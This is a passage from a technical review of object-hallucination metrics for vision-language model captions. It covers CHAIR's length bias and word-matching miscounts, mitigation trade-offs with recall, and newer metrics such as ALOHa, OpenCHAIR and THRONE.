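In practice, CHAIRi also rises with caption length. In *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave 12 LVLMs 25 different prompts for each of 256 COCO images. Across prompts, each model's average caption length correlated with its CHAIR scores, at 0.91 or higher for CHAIRs and between 0.75 and 0.99 for CHAIRi. The assumption of a constant error rate is therefore too simple, because a larger share of the object mentions is wrong in longer captions.

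Wei and colleagues conclude that prompts affect hallucination only by changing the length of the caption. Their data fit this well but cannot prove it, because a prompt that asks for more detail may also encourage the model to guess.

Their correction, LeHaCE, compares models at equal length. It fits a straight line to each model's results:

predicted CHAIR score = α + β × caption length in words

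The slope β shows how fast hallucination grows with length, and the line gives an estimated score at any chosen length. These are some of the results on COCO:

| Model | CHAIRs at 20 words | CHAIRs at 80 words | CHAIRi at 20 words | CHAIRi at 80 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 5.6 | 37.5 | 2.4 | 10.6 |
| Gemini-Pro-Vision | 8.0 | 21.8 | 4.3 | 7.1 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 8.2 | 48.6 | 3.9 | 14.3 |
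| LLaVA | 14.5 | 32.0 | 7.2 | 10.5 |

InstructBLIP has the lowest CHAIRs of the 12 models at 20 words but only the seventh lowest at 80, while LLaVA goes from eleventh lowest to fourth. InstructBLIP's excellent scores in Li and colleagues' experiment may therefore partly reflect the length of its captions, which were by far the shortest.

To test LeHaCE's stability, Wei and colleagues scored each model with three separate sets of prompts and measured how much the results varied. With five prompts per set, the standard deviation of mPLUG-Owl2's CHAIRs was 44% of the mean when they averaged over prompts, and 6% with LeHaCE. With at least five prompts per set, LeHaCE was more stable than averaging for all 12 models on both CHAIR scores. With three prompts per set, it was sometimes less stable.

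LeHaCE needs several prompts, so it can't correct a score from the usual protocol, which uses only one. The line is also unreliable outside the range of lengths that a model produced. Below about nine words, for example, InstructBLIP's line gives a negative CHAIRs. The number of objects named can still differ greatly between captions of equal length.

### Fewer errors or fewer objects?

As with CHAIR-DPO, a mitigation method may lower CHAIR partly by making a model name fewer objects. Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, tested six methods on three models and measured object recall along with CHAIR. VCD and M3ID compare the model's predictions with and without clear visual information, AGLA and CAAC adjust its attention, and CEI and AFTER change its internal representations. The table gives the results for two of the models:

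| Method | LLaVA-NeXT CHAIRs | LLaVA-NeXT recall | LLaVA-1.5 CHAIRs | LLaVA-1.5 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0 | 64.7 | 46.6 | 79.6 |
| VCD | 42.6 | 69.9 | 53.8 | 80.0 |
| M3ID | 40.8 | 65.2 | 56.2 | 82.2 |
| AGLA | 29.6 | 59.4 | 55.2 | 78.2 |
| AFTER | 25.8 | 62.9 | 39.6 | 76.5 |
| CAAC | 30.0 | 64.8 | 38.2 | 74.4 |
| CEI | 30.6 | 64.5 | 31.0 | 68.6 |

On LLaVA-NeXT, CHAIRs and recall correlated at 0.73, so methods with fewer hallucinations also tended to name fewer real objects. That figure comes from only seven data points, but the published scores for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP give higher correlations, of about 0.90 and 0.79.

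Only CAAC and CEI lowered CHAIRs on LLaVA-NeXT while keeping recall almost unchanged. Members of the same team developed both methods. Neither method preserved recall on the other two models. On LLaVA-1.5, CEI cut CHAIRs by a third, but recall fell by 11 points.

Captions can name fewer objects even as they get longer, so checking length alone would not reveal the change. With AFTER, LLaVA-NeXT's captions grew from 173 to 216 tokens on average, while CHAIRs and recall both fell.

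Fazli and colleagues say they describe a pattern but do not show why each method behaves as it does. The pattern also has exceptions. Wang and Lai's CLOSE method, built on their self-questioning result, reduced hallucinations on LLaVA-1.5-7B with little loss of real objects.

CLOSE works while the model is writing. When the model first names an object, CLOSE asks it whether that object is in the image. It combines the probability of a yes with a second estimate, based on the model's internal representations, and ranks the mention against earlier ones. If the mention is among the riskiest, CLOSE goes back, bans the object's name and lets the model continue differently. The user chooses what share of mentions to refuse. In this table, the object counts include each object once per image:

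| Share refused | CHAIRs | Recall | F1 | Real objects | Hallucinated objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 80.1 | 82.9 | 1,232 | 431 |
| 20% | 29.2 | 77.8 | 84.8 | 1,198 | 183 |
| 30% | 16.2 | 71.7 | 82.0 | 1,103 | 92 |
| 40% | 6.6 | 63.0 | 76.8 | 970 | 35 |

At 20%, the captions contained 248 fewer hallucinated objects and only 34 fewer real ones. Recall fell slightly, but F1 rose because precision gained more. Captions were 4% shorter, which is too little to explain the drop in CHAIRs. Most of the benefit came from the yes/no question, since CHAIRs was 30.6 and F1 was 83.6 without the second estimate.

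CLOSE left POPE scores unchanged because it acts only when a model names an object, and POPE answers don't name any. A method can therefore greatly reduce hallucination in captions without affecting POPE scores.

Stricter settings bring the trade-off back. Going from 20% to 40% removed another 148 hallucinated objects, but at the cost of 228 real ones.

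## What the word list and the matching rules get wrong

The experiments above treat CHAIR's label for each object mention as correct. Researchers who checked individual labels found that CHAIR flags words that do not refer to a missing object and misses many things that a model has invented.

### False alarms

CHAIR matches words regardless of context. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes several resulting errors, and Wang and Lai found more when they analysed the script's mistakes. The table gives examples from both sources.

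| Caption text | Object that CHAIR counts |
|---|---|
| an orange cat | orange (the fruit) |
| a woman seated by a window | chair |
| hair tied back | tie |
| there is no dog | dog |
| an empty park that would be nice for people | person |
| a shirt with "cat" printed on it | cat |
| a vessel sink | boat |

As Wang and Lai ran it, the CHAIR script reduces verbs to their base form. "Seated" becomes "seat", which the synonym list maps to "chair", and "tied" becomes "tie", the item of clothing. The metric counts each as a hallucination if the image has no object of that category.

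Wang and Lai wrote fixed rules to remove three kinds of miscount: "orange" as a colour, words that are not nouns, and negated objects. They applied the rules to captions of 500 COCO images, counting each object once per image:

| Model | Official hallucinations | Miscounts | "Orange" as a colour | Not a noun | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 431 | 9 (2%) | 2 | 5 | 92 |
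| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 214 | 51 (24%) | 26 | 24 | 156 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 440 | 127 (29%) | 80 | 44 | 318 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 491 | 140 (29%) | 83 | 57 | 332 |

The Qwen models write longer captions and more often mention the colour orange or say that someone is seated. The script therefore penalises them for a style of description that LLaVA-1.5 rarely uses.

The rules seem accurate. Claude Opus 5.5 twice read the sentences behind 232 removed items and agreed that 228 were not mentions of a present object. The other four came from the phrase "orange fruit" in captions of one image.

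Removing the miscounts reverses the ranking of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. LLaVA's CHAIRs barely changes, from 50.0 to 49.4, but Qwen's falls from 57.8 to 46.0, making it about 3 points better than LLaVA instead of almost 8 points worse.

Miscounts matter even more after mitigation. At its strictest setting for Qwen3-VL-8B, CLOSE left 137 official hallucinations, of which 123 were miscounts. The official CHAIRs was still 24.4, compared with 2.6 without the miscounts. The miscounts remain partly by design, because CLOSE only checks words that pass the same rules and so never acts on a miscount. But a low official score can be misleading, because another method could score much better just by making the model avoid "orange", "seated" and "tied".

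### How many flagged objects are really absent?

The rules cover only some false alarms. They do not catch the vessel sink, for example, or a real object that COCO's annotators missed. Wang and Lai therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 look at the images and judge the hallucinations that remained. It judged every item twice, without knowing which version of the system had written the caption. These are the results for the original Qwen3-VL-8B captions:

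| Verdict | Objects |
|---|---|
| Absent in both passes | 58 |
| Absent in only one pass | 41 |
| Word used in another sense | 114 |
| Present in the image | 33 |
| Borderline case of the category | 41 |
| Unclear, or other disagreement | 26 |
| Total | 313 |

The check confirmed only 58 of the 440 official hallucinations, or 13%. Those 58 came from 54 images, so about 11% of the captions had a confirmed hallucination, compared with an official CHAIRs of 57.8.

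The true number may be higher than 58, which counts only objects that both passes judged absent. Counting objects that either pass judged absent gives 99. The two passes agreed on 82% of items, but the same model made both, so they could share mistakes. Two checks give some support to the model's verdicts. None of the 35 real objects mixed in as controls was judged absent in both passes, and a different Claude model agreed that 17 of 20 sampled objects judged absent in both passes were absent.

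This check covers only Qwen3-VL-8B, so it cannot show which model hallucinates less. The rules catch few miscounts for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but nobody has confirmed its other 422 official hallucinations against the images.

### Repeated mentions lower CHAIRi

CHAIRi counts every mention, so repeating real objects lowers the score. Wang and Lai's counts can be used to estimate the size of this effect.

LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions named 431 hallucinated and 1,232 real objects, counting each object once per image. That makes 26% of the objects hallucinated, but CHAIRi, which counts repeated mentions, was only 14.0%. For both figures to be right, the captions must have mentioned each real object at least 2.1 times on average. The same calculation for Qwen3-VL-8B gives at least 3.4 mentions.

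| Hallucinated share | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Of all mentions (CHAIRi) | 14.0% | 9.5% |
| Of distinct objects | 25.9% | 26.6% |
| Of distinct objects, without miscounts | 25.5% | 20.5% |

Qwen3-VL-8B's large lead on CHAIRi disappears when each object is counted only once, and part of it returns when the miscounts are then removed. Chen and colleagues provide an independent check, because they score only the first mention of each object and leave out "orange". On 5,000 COCO images, they found hallucination rates of 25.1% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 20.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B, close to the rates in the last row of the table.

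CHAIRi correctly measures the share of object mentions that are invented, but using it to estimate the share of distinct named objects that are invented underestimates that share by almost half for LLaVA and by more for Qwen3-VL-8B.

### Hallucinations that CHAIR cannot see

The survey *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025) criticises CHAIR for its fixed set of COCO objects and synonyms. In an example of this problem from Wang and Lai, Qwen3-VL-8B described a small black appliance in a kitchen as "possibly a coffee maker or toaster". CHAIR counted the toaster as a hallucination but ignored the coffee maker, which was also absent. CLOSE then banned "toaster", and the model wrote "coffee maker or blender" instead. The official count fell to zero, although the caption still suggested two absent appliances.

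Wang and Lai tested CLOSE on 500 AMBER images to see how common such substitutions are. AMBER's word list is longer than COCO's but still leaves out many nouns. Claude Opus 5.5 judged every noun in Qwen3-VL-8B's captions in two separate passes, and a noun counted as hallucinated only if Claude judged it absent in both.

| Objects that CLOSE checks | Hallucinations on AMBER's list | Hallucinations not on the list | Real objects |
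|---|---|---|---|
| None | 159 | 153 | 5,750 |
| Those on AMBER's list | 0 | 210 | 4,940 |
| Those on the list and other common nouns | 2 | 7 | 4,346 |

Almost half of the original hallucinations were of objects not on the list. Checking only listed objects removed all 159 listed hallucinations but increased the unlisted ones from 153 to 210. A score based on the list would have been perfect, even though the total number of hallucinations fell by only a third.

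The bottom row used about 21,000 nouns from WordNet, a large dictionary database. This nearly eliminated hallucinations of both kinds, but also lost 24% of the real objects. The test covers one model and one method, so it does not show that other methods cause substitutions. But any method that trains or filters a model with a fixed list could have the same side effect, and a metric with the same list would not detect it.

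The synonym list also makes CHAIR miss errors within the official vocabulary. For example, CHAIR accepts a caption that calls a sheep a goat, and it accepts "bride" if anyone is in the picture.

CHAIR does not detect wrong counts either. Chen and colleagues give the example of a caption that puts one person on the left and another on the right when the image has only one. In one of Wang and Lai's examples, a caption described bottles scattered around a table where only one bottle was visible. CHAIR counts "bottle" as correct whether the image shows one or several. It also misses wrong colours, wrong actions and omissions.

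### ALOHa: matching by meaning

Several newer metrics try to repair these faults with language models. Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *ALOHa*, replaced both the word list and the literal matching. Their metric works as follows:

1. A language model (GPT-3.5 in the main experiments) lists the visible objects in the caption under test, including descriptions such as "white shirt". It does the same for the human reference captions. An object detector adds the objects it finds in the image to the reference list.
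2. A program adds a plain version of each reference object, so that "shirt" can match "white shirt". It does not do this for the tested caption, so an unsupported "purple shirt" can still lose points. Objects that the caption marks as uncertain are left out, and for "a fork or a knife" the better-matching option counts.
3. A text embedding model turns each object phrase into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity between two phrases is the cosine similarity of their lists, here between 0 and 1.
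4. The Hungarian method, a standard algorithm for assignment problems, pairs caption objects with reference objects one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
5. Each object's score is its similarity to its partner. The caption's score is the lowest of its object scores, because a single hallucination is enough to make the caption wrong.

Unlike CHAIR, a higher score is better. Suppose a caption names a dog and a cat, while the references name a dog and a tree. The similarities might be:

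| | Reference: dog | Reference: tree |
|---|---|---|
| Caption: dog | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Caption: cat | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Pairing dog with dog and cat with tree gives a total of 1.1, compared with 0.8 for the other arrangement. The cat therefore scores 0.1, and so does the whole caption. If objects could share a match, the cat would be paired with the dog and score 0.6, making the hallucination harder to spot.

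Petryk and colleagues used three sets of captions to measure how often each metric could identify a hallucinated object in a caption known to contain one. HAT contains COCO captions in which experts marked the errors. FOIL contains COCO captions with one object swapped for a similar one, such as a bus for a car. The team made nocaps-FOIL the same way from NoCaps, which has many objects outside COCO's categories.

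| Test set | CHAIR | ALOHa |
|---|---|---|
| HAT | 6.7% | 20.3% |
| nocaps-FOIL | 14.4% | 45.2% |
| FOIL | 79.0% | 40.0% |

The ALOHa paper's abstract reports that ALOHa identifies "13.6% more" hallucinated objects on HAT and "30.8% more" on NoCaps. These are differences in percentage points, and ALOHa found about three times as many as CHAIR on both datasets. The scoring slightly favored CHAIR, which got credit if any object it flagged was a hallucination, while ALOHa got credit only if its lowest-scoring object was one.

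Still, ALOHa failed on about four fifths of the HAT captions. Part of this failure was unavoidable, because HAT includes wrong verbs and relations, which neither metric is designed to find. CHAIR did far better than ALOHa on FOIL, where the swapped words come from COCO's own categories, so literal matching can beat matching by meaning when the objects are on the list.

ALOHa also brings new sources of error:

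- **Similar but different objects.** In one example, a hallucinated electric guitar scored highly because the references mentioned an acoustic guitar.
- **Mistakes by the language model.** About 3% of the objects that GPT-3.5 extracted from the reference captions were not in the text.
- **Changes to the language model.** Closed models can change or disappear, and their answers can vary slightly even at settings meant to prevent this. With the open model Koala, ALOHa was much worse at telling which captions contained hallucinations.
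- **Incomplete references.** ALOHa needs human captions that cover the important contents of the image. This is a particular concern for LVLMs, whose long captions often name details that a one-sentence reference leaves out.

### OpenCHAIR and THRONE

OpenCHAIR, which Assaf Ben-Kish and colleagues introduced in *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations* (2024), changes the test images as well as the matching. A language model writes captions with a wide variety of objects, and an image generator produces a picture for each. A language model then compares the objects in the tested model's description of the picture with the original caption. OpenCHAIR can therefore cover far more than CHAIR's 80 kinds of object. But the image generator may leave out something the caption mentions or add something it doesn't, and the language model can make mistakes in matching.

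*THRONE* (2024), by Prannay Kaul and colleagues, keeps a fixed list of categories but uses language models to judge whether each description states that an object of a given category is present. A good language model should not count "orange cat" as fruit or "no dog" as a dog. However, the method still misses objects outside the list, and the language model's misreadings cause errors in the score.

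### Is COCO a fair test?

Even with better matching, CHAIR scores on COCO images may be too optimistic. In *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), Gregor Geigle and colleagues object that developers have used COCO extensively to train LVLMs, so a model may hallucinate less on COCO than on unfamiliar images. They also object to measuring hallucination with questions instead of open-ended captions, a criticism that applies to POPE but not to CHAIR.

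Results on other datasets are consistent with the first objection. Chen and colleagues tested six LVLMs on COCO and on Objects365, another collection of labelled photographs. The average share of hallucinated objects was 21.4% on COCO and 38.8% on Objects365. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it rose from 20.8% to 43.7%. Familiarity with COCO may explain the difference, but Objects365 also has different categories and annotations, which could make the task harder or cause more false alarms.

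### The case for keeping CHAIR

CHAIR takes little compute and gives the same score every time for the same captions. It needs no judging model, so scores from different years do not depend on which version of a commercial model was available. Petryk and colleagues call its string matching reliable within its fixed set of objects and acknowledge that their own metric, ALOHa, is much slower.

Some of CHAIR's faults are easy to repair without giving up these advantages. Wang and Lai use fixed rules for colours, verbs and negations, and report the corrected scores next to the official ones. Readers can compare the official scores with those in older papers and use the corrected scores to judge how much of the official score is noise.

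Whether the noise matters depends on the comparison. Chen and colleagues used CHAIR's labels to study seven methods of detecting hallucinations from a model's internal signals or output probabilities. One of their main findings was that a word's position in the caption predicts hallucination about as well as many of these methods do. They left out "orange" from the main analysis because Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-8B often used it as a colour, then ran two checks:

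- They put "orange" back in. The main conclusions did not change.
- They gave each caption and its list of objects to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which removed words that did not refer to objects in the image, such as "phone" in "phone number". It saw only the text. For Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL2-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, this removed 10–15% of the objects, but the methods still performed similarly relative to one another.

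These checks support using CHAIR to compare detectors on the same captions, because every detector is scored against the same wrong labels. They give weaker support for comparing models, because the script miscounts far more often on Qwen3-VL-8B's captions than on LLaVA-1.5-7B's. The checks do not cover hallucinations outside the official vocabulary.
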